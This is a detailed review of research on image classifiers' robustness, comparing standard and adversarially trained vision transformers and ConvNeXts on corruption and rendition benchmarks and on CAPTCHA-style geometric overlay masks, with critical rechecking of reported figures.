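The pictures are unusually hard to classify because the search mixed two classes and looked for cases near the boundary between them. A model that does poorly on them could still classify ordinary generated pictures well. All 21 models were adversarially trained, so the study also cannot show whether that training made their judgements more or less like those of humans, compared with standard models.

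## Does it extend to corruptions, drawings and other natural shifts?

Transformers and ConvNeXts with ℓ∞ adversarial training usually recognise drawings and restyled pictures somewhat better than standard models of the same design. They usually do worse overall on noisy, blurred and foggy photographs, and much worse on unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. These are average-case tests, unlike ImageNet-UA, where the fog and snow are optimised to cause errors.

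### What each test set changes

| Test set | What changes | How the images came about |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital effects | Programs apply 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs |
| 3D Common Corruptions | Corruptions that depend on the layout of the scene | Programs take the scene's geometry into account |
| ImageNet-R | Medium and style | 30,000 artworks, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes |
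| ImageNet-Sketch | Colour and most texture disappear | 50,000 black-and-white, sketch-like images of all 1,000 classes |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Texture | Style-transfer software repaints the photographs |
| ImageNet-A | Nothing artificial | Real photographs on which a ResNet-50 fails |
| LAION-C | Distortions meant to be new to models trained on web data | Its makers designed it for web-scale models |

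*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure performance under common corruptions instead of worst-case ones. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost and fog) and digital effects (brightness, contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression).

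*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) points out that these corruptions leave out much of what happens to real photographs. Real fog, for example, hides a distant car more than a near one, so imitating it requires knowing how far away each object is. 3D Common Corruptions adds this kind of information.

Models trained on billions of web images may score well on the older sets only because they have seen similar pictures, since the web contains plenty of blurred photographs and drawings. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduces new distortions, and it also tests people in a psychophysics laboratory. Two large comparisons of adversarially trained models, ARES and OODRobustBench, include neither LAION-C nor 3D Common Corruptions, so they don't measure the effect of norm-bounded training on either set.

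### Standard and adversarially trained pairs

The best evidence on transformers and ConvNeXts comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES, covers 55 ImageNet models, many of them in pairs with the same architecture and size. They trained most of the robust models themselves, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 with three attack steps. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the robust XCiTs with their lighter recipe.

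ARES reports ImageNet-C results as a score relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. It divides the model's error on each of the 15 corruptions by AlexNet's error, averages the ratios and subtracts the average from 1. If AlexNet misclassified 80% of the images under every corruption and a model misclassified 40%, the model would score 50%, although its accuracy would be 60%. A score of zero means the model does as badly as AlexNet.

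Each cell below shows the standard model's result first, then the adversarially trained model's. All results are percentage accuracies except the ImageNet-C scores. ObjectNet consists of photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

| Model | Clean | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Stylized | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 / 77.1 | 53.2 / 38.8 | 51.3 / 56.8 | 38.2 / 43.6 | 21.5 / 23.6 | 36.6 / 12.2 | 26.3 / 16.5 |
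| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 / 78.1 | 55.4 / 40.7 | 53.5 / 59.4 | 40.1 / 45.1 | 23.9 / 25.2 | 41.3 / 14.1 | 27.1 / 17.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 / 76.8 | 45.6 / 39.3 | 46.6 / 53.5 | 32.4 / 39.3 | 17.9 / 22.7 | 35.8 / 13.1 | 25.5 / 15.5 |
| XCiT-S | 82.4 / 73.3 | 50.1 / 28.5 | 45.0 / 45.7 | 32.9 / 31.2 | 19.5 / 18.4 | 31.3 / 6.3 | 23.7 / 12.7 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 / 73.4 | 34.3 / 36.6 | 32.8 / 50.7 | 23.7 / 35.7 | 10.9 / 22.2 | 11.4 / 8.9 | 13.2 / 12.7 |
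| ResNet-50 | 75.9 / 66.1 | 23.3 / 15.3 | 35.4 / 40.3 | 23.0 / 21.8 | 7.4 / 13.2 | 0.1 / 2.6 | 17.9 / 9.1 |

Adversarial training raises ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-R and Sketch by more than five points each, even though it lowers clean accuracy by nearly seven. Swin-B gains about seven points on each. The XCiT pair shows almost no benefit, but it was trained with a different recipe, so we can't tell whether the architecture is responsible.

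ViT-B appears to gain far more than the others, with 18 points on ImageNet-R and 12 on Sketch. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as data augmentation, which compensates for how little a ViT's design assumes about images. A simpler explanation is that the standard ViT-B is a weak baseline, with 75.8% clean accuracy. ARES also includes a ViT-B with MAE pre-training, which uses unlabeled images and trains the model to fill in hidden parts of them. This version reaches 83.6% on clean images, 49.8% on ImageNet-R and 36.4% on Sketch. Compared with it, the adversarially trained ViT-B is one point better on ImageNet-R, slightly worse on Sketch, and far worse on ImageNet-C (36.6 versus 49.4) and ImageNet-A (8.9% versus 37.7%).

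Extra training data also helps more than adversarial training on most of these sets. A standard ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K scores 62.0% on ImageNet-R and 48.8% on Sketch, about five points above the adversarially trained version on each. The exception is Stylized-ImageNet, where the adversarially trained model beat the pre-trained standard one in six of the eight cases where Liu and colleagues tested both versions of an architecture, though never with an accuracy much above 25%.

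This pattern fits their finding that adversarially trained models rely more on coarse shape and less on fine texture. Yet their conclusion lists style transfer among the changes these models handle especially poorly. Absolute accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet is low for every model, but adversarial training raised it in every pair except the three XCiT pairs.

Adversarial training clearly hurts accuracy on unaltered photographs. ConvNeXt-B drops from 36.6% to 12.2% on ImageNet-A and from 26.3% to 16.5% on ObjectNet, both larger losses than on clean images. It also drops from 19.9% to 11.5% on ImageNet-V, which shows 3D objects from viewpoints chosen by an attack. ResNet-50's small gain on ImageNet-A is probably meaningless, because the set was built from images that a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong, which gives any other model, including a retrained ResNet-50, an advantage.

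These losses may occur because adversarial training can make models rely more on features that merely accompany an object, such as its usual background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) makes this argument, and finds in its analysis that models trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes rely on these features regardless of the features' scale. Such reliance would lower accuracy on ObjectNet, where backgrounds are random. However, the ARES models were trained against ℓ∞ changes, and nobody has shown that this mechanism explains their results.

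### How a model can lose less and still be worse

Papers often report how many points of accuracy a model loses on a shifted test set. A model can do better on this measure just because it started with lower accuracy, as happens with ImageNet-Sketch.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Sketch accuracy | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, standard | 82.4 | 32.9 | 49.5 | 39.9% |
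| XCiT-S, adversarially trained | 73.3 | 31.2 | 42.1 | 42.6% |
| Swin-B, standard | 83.4 | 32.4 | 51.0 | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained | 76.8 | 39.3 | 37.5 | 51.2% |

The adversarially trained XCiT-S is 1.7 percentage points less accurate on drawings than the standard one, so the standard model is the better choice for labeling them. The adversarially trained model looks more robust because it loses 7.4 fewer points between clean images and drawings and keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, but it starts 9.1 points lower. The adversarially trained Swin-B starts 6.6 points lower than the standard one but loses 13.5 fewer, so it is 6.9 points more accurate on drawings.

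The same caution applies to corruption severity. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained models lose accuracy more slowly than other models as ImageNet-C corruptions become more severe, and they interpret this as resistance to severe corruption. But a model that loses accuracy more slowly can still be less accurate at every severity. The standard model has the better overall ImageNet-C score in every pair in the table except ViT-B.

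### Does it help on noise and blur and hurt on fog and contrast?

Many researchers expect norm-bounded training to help with noise and blur but to hurt with fog and low contrast. Early tests, mostly of convolutional networks, support the second prediction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that both adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise considerably lowered accuracy on severe fog and contrast changes. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ training can strongly reduce overall accuracy on ImageNet-C, again with the largest drops on fog and contrast.

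*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports more favourable results. It finds that ℓp training improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 images if the training radius is well chosen. ℓp training also beats training on simple Gaussian noise, partly because a model trained on noise of one strength can overfit to that strength. The choice of radius may therefore explain most of the disagreement between these studies.

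A radius that suits corruptions may not suit attacks, however, and a model can do well on corruptions with almost no norm-bounded robustness. PLAT, a method from the same work that limits changes by LPIPS distance, is among the leaders on the common-corruptions list in *RobustBench* (2020), which is separate from its norm-bounded lists. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested PLAT on CIFAR-10 and found 94.7% accuracy on clean images and 80.3% on shifted ones, but 0.1% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. An ordinary ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had 83.4%, 64.6% and 49.4% on the same measures. CARD-Deck, which ranked first for corruptions, had only 1.0% accuracy under the attack.

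For transformers and ConvNeXts, Liu and colleagues report only the average over the fifteen corruptions, but for ConvNeXt-B that is enough to rule out one version of the common claim, that only fog and contrast get worse. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-B's average score by 14.4 points. If the other thirteen corruptions stayed the same, the scores on fog and contrast would have to fall by an average of 14.4 × 15 / 2 = 108 points. Even a standard model with perfect accuracy on both would have to become worse than AlexNet to fall that far. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B must therefore do worse on some of the other thirteen too. For Swin-B, the corresponding drop is 47 points, which is large but possible, so its average does not rule out the claim.

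The most detailed results for a transformer come from *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022), which uses a different kind of adversarial training. Its method, DAT, represents each image as a sequence of codes from a learned visual vocabulary and makes the adversarial changes in that representation, without the usual norm bound on pixels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for all fifteen corruptions with a ViT and for ten of them with a ResNet-50.

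| Group | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian +9.4, shot +12.2, impulse +11.9 | Gaussian +3.8, impulse +4.3 |
| Blur | Defocus +7.2, glass +6.8, motion +4.2, zoom +9.2 | Defocus −1.6, glass +6.9, motion −0.4, zoom +1.7 |
| Weather | Snow +11.9, frost +8.7, fog +8.0 | Frost +2.9, fog lower |
| Digital | Brightness +3.4, contrast +11.5, elastic +5.1, pixelation +1.8, JPEG +7.7 | Pixelation +0.8, contrast lower |

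The ResNet-50 roughly follows the expected pattern, except that it also gets slightly worse on two of the four kinds of blur. The ViT improves on everything, including fog and contrast. Training on adversarial changes therefore doesn't always hurt performance on fog and contrast, but these figures don't show whether a ViT would also avoid this harm with ℓ∞ training.

*Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) trained a CrossViT, a transformer that processes image patches of two sizes, on rotations and adversarial examples. The model's activity matched recordings from the visual cortex well, but it did not strongly resist common corruptions, which surprised the researchers.

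Which architecture does better can also depend on the dataset. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained architectures. Convolutional networks did better than transformers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, transformers such as CoAtNet and ViTAE did best, though both include convolutions.

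The released ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found them considerably harder to classify than images with the same corruptions applied in memory, because compression makes further subtle changes. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for the same model under the same named corruption.

The meaning of "adversarial training" also varies between papers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 on images with Gaussian blur or noise, without searching for harmful changes. Accuracy improved on 1,000 new images with the same type of corruption and hardly changed on clean ones. This is evidence that a ViT can learn to handle a corruption it was trained on, which is a much weaker result than showing that robustness from ℓ∞ training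 carries over to corruptions.

### Attacks on images that have already shifted

OODRobustBench takes images from a shifted test set, such as foggy photographs, and applies the same norm-bounded attack that the model was trained against. The model must classify images that are both foggy and attacked, which is harder than classifying images that are only foggy.

Li and colleagues evaluated 706 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their shifts include the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions and, for ImageNet, four sets of natural images: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ordinary test set. The overall score gives the corruptions and the natural sets equal weight, however many images each contains:

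R_shifted = (R_corruptions + R_natural) / 2

On ImageNet, robust accuracy at 4/255 falls by an average of 27 points under these shifts. The pattern across corruptions is clearer on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues report average losses of 30 points under fog and 32 under contrast changes, but only 12, 9 and 8 under impulse, Gaussian and shot noise. This agrees with the common view that adversarially trained models cope better with noise than with fog. There are exceptions, such as HAT, an adversarial training method that does well on ordinary images but loses 46 points under Gaussian noise.

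The models with the highest robust accuracy on ordinary images tend to lose the most percentage points on shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, the leading model's robust accuracy falls from 70.7% to 44.4%, a loss of 26.3 points, while a much weaker model's falls from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, and each extra point on ordinary images brings less than a point on shifted ones. But the leading model is still far more accurate after the shift, and it keeps 63% of its robust accuracy, compared with 58% for the weaker model.

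### Predicting shifted robustness from unshifted robustness

For each shift, Li and colleagues plotted every model's robust accuracy on ordinary images against its robust accuracy on shifted images and fitted a straight line:

R_shifted ≈ a × R_unshifted + b

The slope a is the number of points gained on shifted images for each point gained on ordinary ones. R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains, exceeds 0.9 for most shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had found similar trends in the plain accuracy of standard models under many natural shifts, though not all. RobustBench had also reported a trend in robust accuracy, but Li and colleagues note that it covered only three CIFAR-10 shifts and 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets.

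Adversarial training also makes plain accuracy under some corruptions easier to predict. For Gaussian and shot noise on CIFAR-10, R² is near zero among standard models and about 0.8 among adversarially trained ones. Noise lowers accuracy much more in some standard models than in others, and adversarial training reduces those differences. The size of the increase in R² is uncertain because the figures for standard models come from an earlier analysis that transformed the accuracies before fitting the line.

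The predicted ceiling is the line's value for a model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images, or 100a + b, where a is the slope and b is the intercept. For example, a line with a slope of 0.45 and an intercept of −2 predicts 25% robust accuracy on shifted images for a model with 60% on ordinary ones, and a ceiling of 43%. Li and colleagues report the same ceiling for ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, they report a slope of about 0.1, so ten more points of ordinary ℓ∞ robustness would add only about one point on attacked foggy images.

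The 43% ceiling is uncertain because it is extrapolated well beyond the data. In 2023, the best ImageNet models had about 60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The linear fit is also relatively poor for noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A, and it gets worse when the weaker models are left out. The models that depart from the line are therefore mostly strong ones, which matter most for predicting how future models will do. The low slope for fog is good evidence that ℓ∞ progress has so far done little for attacked foggy images, but it is weaker evidence that no ℓ∞-trained model could do better.

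To find models that beat the trend, Li and colleagues subtract the robustness the line predicts under a shift from the robustness they measure, and call the difference adversarial effective robustness. ViT had the highest among the architectures they compared. Extra training data and larger models also raised it under image shifts, whereas most advanced augmentation methods lowered it, even though they raised robust accuracy itself. A model with a positive value is not necessarily the best choice, because it can beat a low prediction and still be less accurate than other models.

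The benchmark also includes six unseen attacks on ordinary images. Robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to other norms and larger radii fairly well, with R² above 0.7 in every case. It poorly predicts robustness to StAdv, which bends the image, and to two attacks that limit LPIPS distance. On CIFAR-10, the R² for ℓ∞-trained models is close to zero for StAdv and for one of the LPIPS attacks. It correlates well with robustness to ReColor, which changes colours, but ReColor's bound of 0.06 keeps those changes small, so this result is consistent with the large losses under Hsiung and colleagues' whole-image hue shifts.

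## Do visible geometric overlays defeat these models, and does training on overlays help?

A regular grid of coloured shapes, blended over a photograph at about half opacity, makes most large standard image models misclassify many pictures that people can still name. Training a ResNet-50 on such grids restores much of its accuracy, even on grids with new shapes, but helps less when the colours are new. The two studies behind these results report no results for adversarially trained vision transformers or ConvNeXts, so it is unclear whether norm-bounded adversarial training helps against these grids.

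### How the masks work

Jabary and colleagues collected and hand-labelled 1,600 images from hCaptcha and imitated the patterns on them with three masks, Circle, Diamond and Square. They also made Knit, a variant of Diamond with overlapping shapes. They left out an hCaptcha pattern made of words because earlier research had shown that it is easy to counter.

Density sets how many shapes a mask has in each row and column and how deeply it nests them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Opacity, written α, sets how strongly the mask covers the picture. Where the mask has the colour value m, a pixel value x becomes

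x′ = (1 − α)x + αm

At 50% opacity, a pixel value of 0.4 under a white shape becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The contrast between two neighbouring pixels under the same shape falls by half. Anyone who knows the mask can recover the original value, apart from rounding errors, by calculating (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. The picture's information is therefore still present at this opacity, but it is hard to separate from the pattern.

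To choose the mask settings, Jabary and colleagues tried combinations of density and opacity on a CLIP model with a ViT encoder, looking for masks that caused many errors but kept a high similarity score. They settled on a density of 70 and opacities from 50 to 170 out of 255, or roughly 20% to 67%. Adding a one-step norm-bounded attack to the masks generally made the results worse. The search used only 5 to 20 images per combination and was a rough guide at best. According to Jabary's thesis, it favoured the diamond mask, but circles did the most damage in the later average-case tests, which applied the same mask to every image at a given opacity.

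Without any special training, EVA01, a large transformer, correctly classified 94.4% of the 1,600 original images scraped from hCaptcha. The much larger accuracy losses below come from rebuilt masks that the researchers selected partly for the errors they caused.

### How much accuracy each mask costs

In their largest test, Jabary and colleagues used about 10,000 photographs from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They shrank the photographs to 128×128 pixels, a standard size for CAPTCHAs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the models lost. The ConvNeXt is the XXLarge version, and the ResNet is an enlarged ResNet-50.

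| Model | Mask | 10% opacity | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Circle | 5.6 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| | Diamond | 2.1 | 14.1 | 27.6 | 44.9 | 60.6 |
| | Square | 6.0 | 19.2 | 34.4 | 56.5 | 73.5 |
| ViT-H | Circle | 2.8 | 21.2 | 47.8 | 71.4 | 85.6 |
| | Diamond | −0.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 32.9 |
| | Square | 2.3 | 10.8 | 26.9 | 55.8 | 78.9 |
| ResNet | Circle | 17.0 | 63.5 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
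| | Diamond | 10.9 | 42.9 | 69.3 | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| | Square | 10.3 | 36.3 | 66.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 |

At 20% opacity and above, circles are the most harmful mask for both the ConvNeXt and the ViT-H. Diamonds harm the ViT-H much less than the ConvNeXt: at 50% opacity, they lower the ViT-H's score by 33 points and the ConvNeXt's by 61. For the ResNet, however, circles are the least harmful of the three masks at 50% opacity.

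The models started from different accuracies, so points lost do not show which model copes best. Subtracting the losses at 50% opacity from each model's clean accuracy gives the percentages still correct:

| Model | Clean | Circle | Diamond | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 84.8 | 1.6 | 24.1 | 11.3 |
| EVA02-L | 92.7 | 22.5 | 37.4 | 22.7 |
| ViT-H | 93.1 | 7.6 | 60.2 | 14.2 |
| ViT-L | 91.5 | 24.4 | 48.6 | 31.4 |
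| ResNet | 89.5 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Under circles, the ViT-H loses slightly more points than the ConvNeXt but still gets more images right. The smaller ViT-L beats the ViT-H under circles and squares but does worse under diamonds, so neither ViT is more robust to masks in general.

The models must have chosen from a much longer list of labels than ImageNette's ten classes. Under circles at 50% opacity, the ConvNeXt's top five guesses included the correct label for only 3.7% of images, whereas five labels picked at random from ten would include it half the time.

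A second test used 2,000 full-size ImageNette photographs, from which Jabary and colleagues kept only those that every model classified correctly (about 1,660, judging from the reported percentages). Circles at 50% opacity lowered the ConvNeXt's accuracy by 62 points and the ViT-H's by 49, while diamonds lowered them by 34 and 7. The researchers attribute the larger losses in the first test to its smaller images. That is plausible, but the second test also excluded photographs that any model misclassified, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

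The third test used overlays at up to 67% opacity, including the knit mask. Even at 67%, the knit mask lowered the ViT-H's score by only 8 points and the ResNet's by 28, while circles lowered them by 80 and 63. The ResNet was unusually sensitive to both diamonds and knit, so Jabary warned against treating it as typical.

It is unclear which dataset the third test used. Jabary and colleagues describe 5,000 ImageNette photographs, but Jabary's thesis attributes the same figures to a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The figures fit the thesis better. The ResNet's losses level off at about 63 points under circles, diamonds and squares, which suggests it started with an accuracy of about 64%, far below its 89.5% on the shrunken ImageNette images. Every reported loss is also a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests the test used 500 images rather than 5,000. With so few images, gaps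 of two or three points between models mean little.

In this test, the researchers also measured how far the correct class fell in each model's ranking of labels. With circles, it fell an average of 15 places across models at 20% opacity and 311 places at 67%, while the similarity score dropped from 0.45 to 0.07. So by the researchers' own measure, the masks that did the most damage also have the weakest evidence that the picture's meaning survived.

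Jabary and colleagues summarise their results by saying that all models lost more than 50 points and vision transformers lost about 80. All models did lose more than 50 points with circles at 50% opacity on the shrunken images and at 67% opacity in the third test, but ViT-L never lost more than 29.9 points in the second test. Even on the shrunken images, ViT-L lost at most 67 points, so the figure of about 80 does not apply to vision transformers in general.

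### Were any of these models robustified?

Jabary and colleagues set out to test models that had been made more robust, and they describe the vision transformers and two models labelled RoBERTa as supposedly robust. But none of the models in their results had adversarial training on images. The vision transformers had only large-scale pre-training, and their failures show that this is not enough to resist these masks.

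In the second test, with circles at 50% opacity, the smaller RoBERTa model lost 90 points and the larger one lost 63. RoBERTa is a language model, and in a CLIP-type classifier it would encode only the class names, which the mask does not alter. Jabary and colleagues do not name the image encoder, so these losses are not evidence about any particular kind of image model.

The results also list two ViT-H models, one from Apple and one described as the original vision transformer. Their accuracies on the ImageNette sets are identical under every mask and opacity, though their confidence scores on the small images differ slightly. They are probably the same weights loaded under two names. If so, the second row adds no evidence.

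Jabary tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but left it out of the results because it performed poorly. The thesis gives no figures for the model and does not specify whether it did badly on clean images, masked images or both. Jabary could have excluded it for low accuracy on clean images even if the masks barely affected it, so its exclusion is not evidence that adversarial training fails on masks.

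### Thirty-six standard models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, many more than the earlier study, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Plesner and Wattenhofer worked on both studies. The models were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and none had adversarial training.

Zimmerli and colleagues report attack success rates, so lower is better. They averaged the rates within each of six categories and then took the mean of the six averages. The categories are:

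- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness;
- the circle mask at four opacities, from 20% to 55%;
- grids of polygons in seven versions, at opacities from 25% to 50%;
- objects cut out of photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds;
- the corruptions in ImageNet-C;
- the artworks and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

ImageNet-R has no undistorted originals, so Zimmerli and colleagues estimated its success rate from the gap between accuracy on ImageNet-R and accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. They used a similar estimate for ImageNet-C. On attacks where they could calculate the true rate, this estimate was three points too low on average.

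The table gives results for seven of the models, in per cent. Each overall rate is the mean of the six category averages. ConvNeXt-L, SwinV2-L and the two ViTs were all trained on the same set of about 14 million images.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training images (millions) | Circles | Polygons | ImageNet-R | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 1.2 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
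| ViT-B/16 | 88.3 | 14 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 50.2 | 37.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 306.7 | 14 | 54.0 | 44.1 | 42.6 | 31.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 14 | 31.8 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 20.7 |
| SwinV2-L | 198 | 14 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 29.7 | 16.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 | 5,000 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 6.9 | 22.8 |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 142 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 10.3 |

Circles defeat some standard models far more often than others. At 55% opacity, the strongest setting, their success rate is 99.6% against ResNet-50, 91.1% against ViT-L/16 and 49.6% against ConvNeXt-L, but only 12.2% against SwinV2-L. ConvNeXt-L resists both kinds of mask better than the larger ViT-L/16. But the Swin and ViT transformers, which are similar in size, also differ widely from each other, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of convolution versus attention. Training methods and image resolution may matter as much.

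The results agree closely with the earlier study where the two overlap. Circles at 55% opacity lowered the accuracy of Jabary and colleagues' ViT-H by 70.8 points. Zimmerli and colleagues' ViT-H, probably the same model, has 81.3% clean accuracy, and the attack's success rate against it is 86.8%, which implies a loss of 70.6 points.

Models that recognise drawings well do not necessarily resist masks. CLIP ViT-H misclassifies far fewer artworks than SwinV2-L but is about five times as vulnerable to circles. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that very large image collections already include artistic renditions. Photographs under grids of coloured shapes are presumably much rarer on the web, so web-scale training would prepare models less well for them. An overall score that averages the two categories hides this difference.

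DINOv2-G has the lowest overall attack success rate of the 36 models. A smaller DINOv2 model did well on ImageNet-UA, but the gradient-based attacks there may have failed to find its errors. The overlay masks use no gradients, so that doubt does not apply here. The DINOv2 models also provide good evidence that size helps against overlays, because all four have the same listed training data. From the smallest model, with 23 million parameters, to the largest, the success rate of circle overlays falls from 60.2% to 41.9%, 21.2% and 13.4%.

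### Small changes in the pattern

The numbers in a polygon mask's name give the sides per shape, the shapes in each row and column, and the shapes nested inside one another, so 3-4-2 means triangles, four in each row and column, with two nested. Jabary had earlier tried 96 such masks on CIFAR-10 images with a self-ensembled ResNet, a network that combines predictions from several of its own layers. Four shapes per row and two nested shapes worked best. The number of sides hardly mattered, though triangles did slightly better.

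That finding does not hold for the larger models. At 50% opacity, changing triangles to hexagons, from 3-4-2 to 6-4-2, raises the success rate against ConvNeXt-L from 15.9% to 30.2%. Using seven hexagons per row and column raises it to 43.2%. The increase may come partly from coverage, because a hexagon has twice the area of a triangle inscribed in the same circle.

Which model looks safest can also depend on the mask, so testing only circles could lead someone to pick the wrong model for an application where hexagons might appear. The attack success rate against SwinV2-L is 12.2% under the strongest circles but 47.2% under the 6-7-2 hexagon mask. Against DINOv2-G, it is 26.6% under the same circles and 18.3% under the hexagons.

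Zimmerli and colleagues report each model's result on its worst single mask out of eleven: 26.6% for DINOv2-G, 47.2% for SwinV2-L and 49.6% for ConvNeXt-L. These figures are lower bounds on a worst-case test over the same masks. Different masks defeat different photographs, so an attacker who could try all eleven on each photograph would succeed more often.

The most damaging mask tended to be the same within a family of models, such as CLIP, Swin or DINOv2, so an attacker who knows only the family could choose an effective mask without access to the model.

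### Model size and training data

Zimmerli and colleagues first fitted the overall attack success rate (ASR) to one variable at a time. In these fits, ten times as much training data goes with a rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually learn from more images, and the correlation between the two in this sample is 0.59. A joint fit separates them:

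ASR = −0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters) + 137.67

With model size held constant, ten times as much data lowers the predicted rate by less than half a point. Most of the 3.2-point drop in the simple fit therefore reflects the larger models that usually come with more data. Zimmerli and colleagues defend the simple fit as realistic, since nobody trains huge models on small datasets. The simple fit can describe typical models, but it is a poor guide to how more data would affect a given model.

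For ResNet-50, with 1.2 million images and 25.6 million parameters, the joint fit gives

137.67 − 0.46 × 6.08 − 12.53 × 7.41 ≈ 42%

The same calculation predicts about 30% for ConvNeXt-L. The measured rates are 47.5% for the older network and 20.7% for ConvNeXt-L, so the fit underestimates the first and overestimates the second. SwinV2-L has the same number of parameters and training images as ConvNeXt-L, so its predicted rate is also about 30%, but its measured rate is 16.8%. For DINOv2-G, the fit predicts 20% and the measured rate is 10.3%. The fit underestimates the rate for the largest model, PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 2.9 billion parameters. Its predicted rate is 14% and its measured rate is 32%.

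These errors are too large for the fit to replace a matched baseline. If an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L had a rate of 20% on these six categories, comparing it with the fit would suggest that adversarial training had reduced vulnerability by ten points, even though the standard ConvNeXt-L has almost the same rate.

The effect of training data is easier to see in two CLIP models with nearly the same architecture. Both use ViT-L/14 encoders, but one was trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion, selected in a similar way. The larger dataset lowered the overall rate from 27.1% to 24.3% and the rate for circles from 53.3% to 46.7%, but the rate under the 6-7-2 mask rose from 69.0% to 72.7%.

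The choice of training images may also matter. Another ViT-L/14 was trained on two billion images that Apple had filtered for quality. It did better than both of those models against circles at 20% opacity, with a rate of 15.0%, but worse than either at 55%, with 87.7%, so good results on faint overlays do not guarantee good results on strong ones. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects, but they did not test this.

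### Can people read the masked images?

Jabary and colleagues had not tested whether people could still recognise the masked pictures, so Zimmerli and colleagues ran a small study. Six people labelled 25 randomly chosen ImageNette images at each of four opacities, choosing from the ten ImageNette classes with no time limit. The mask was 6-7-2, the strongest polygon mask against most models. Five models labelled all of ImageNette with the same ten choices. The results are accuracies in per cent.

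| Opacity | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on masks | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| 25% | 97.3 | 89.3 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 99.3 |
| 38% | 96.0 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 95.8 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 26.2 | 87.2 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 86.5 |

People's accuracy stayed above 93% at every opacity, so this mask usually preserves enough of the picture for people to choose among ten distinct classes. As opacity rose from 25% to 50%, the ordinary ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 59.5%, while people's fell by only four points. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap between people and a standard vision transformer.

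Three models beat the human average at 25% opacity, and the mask-trained ResNet-50 still does at 38%, although Zimmerli and colleagues write that people were more robust throughout. People clearly lead only at 50%, where the best model trails them by six points. The human average there is based on 140 correct answers out of 150, so it is uncertain by several points, and perhaps by more if all six people saw the same 25 images.

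The researchers also estimate that even the best models misclassify about 13% of the images that people recognise at 50% opacity, but their data do not quite show this. The models labelled thousands of images and each person labelled 25 at that opacity, so for most of the models' errors nobody knows whether a person would have made the same mistake.

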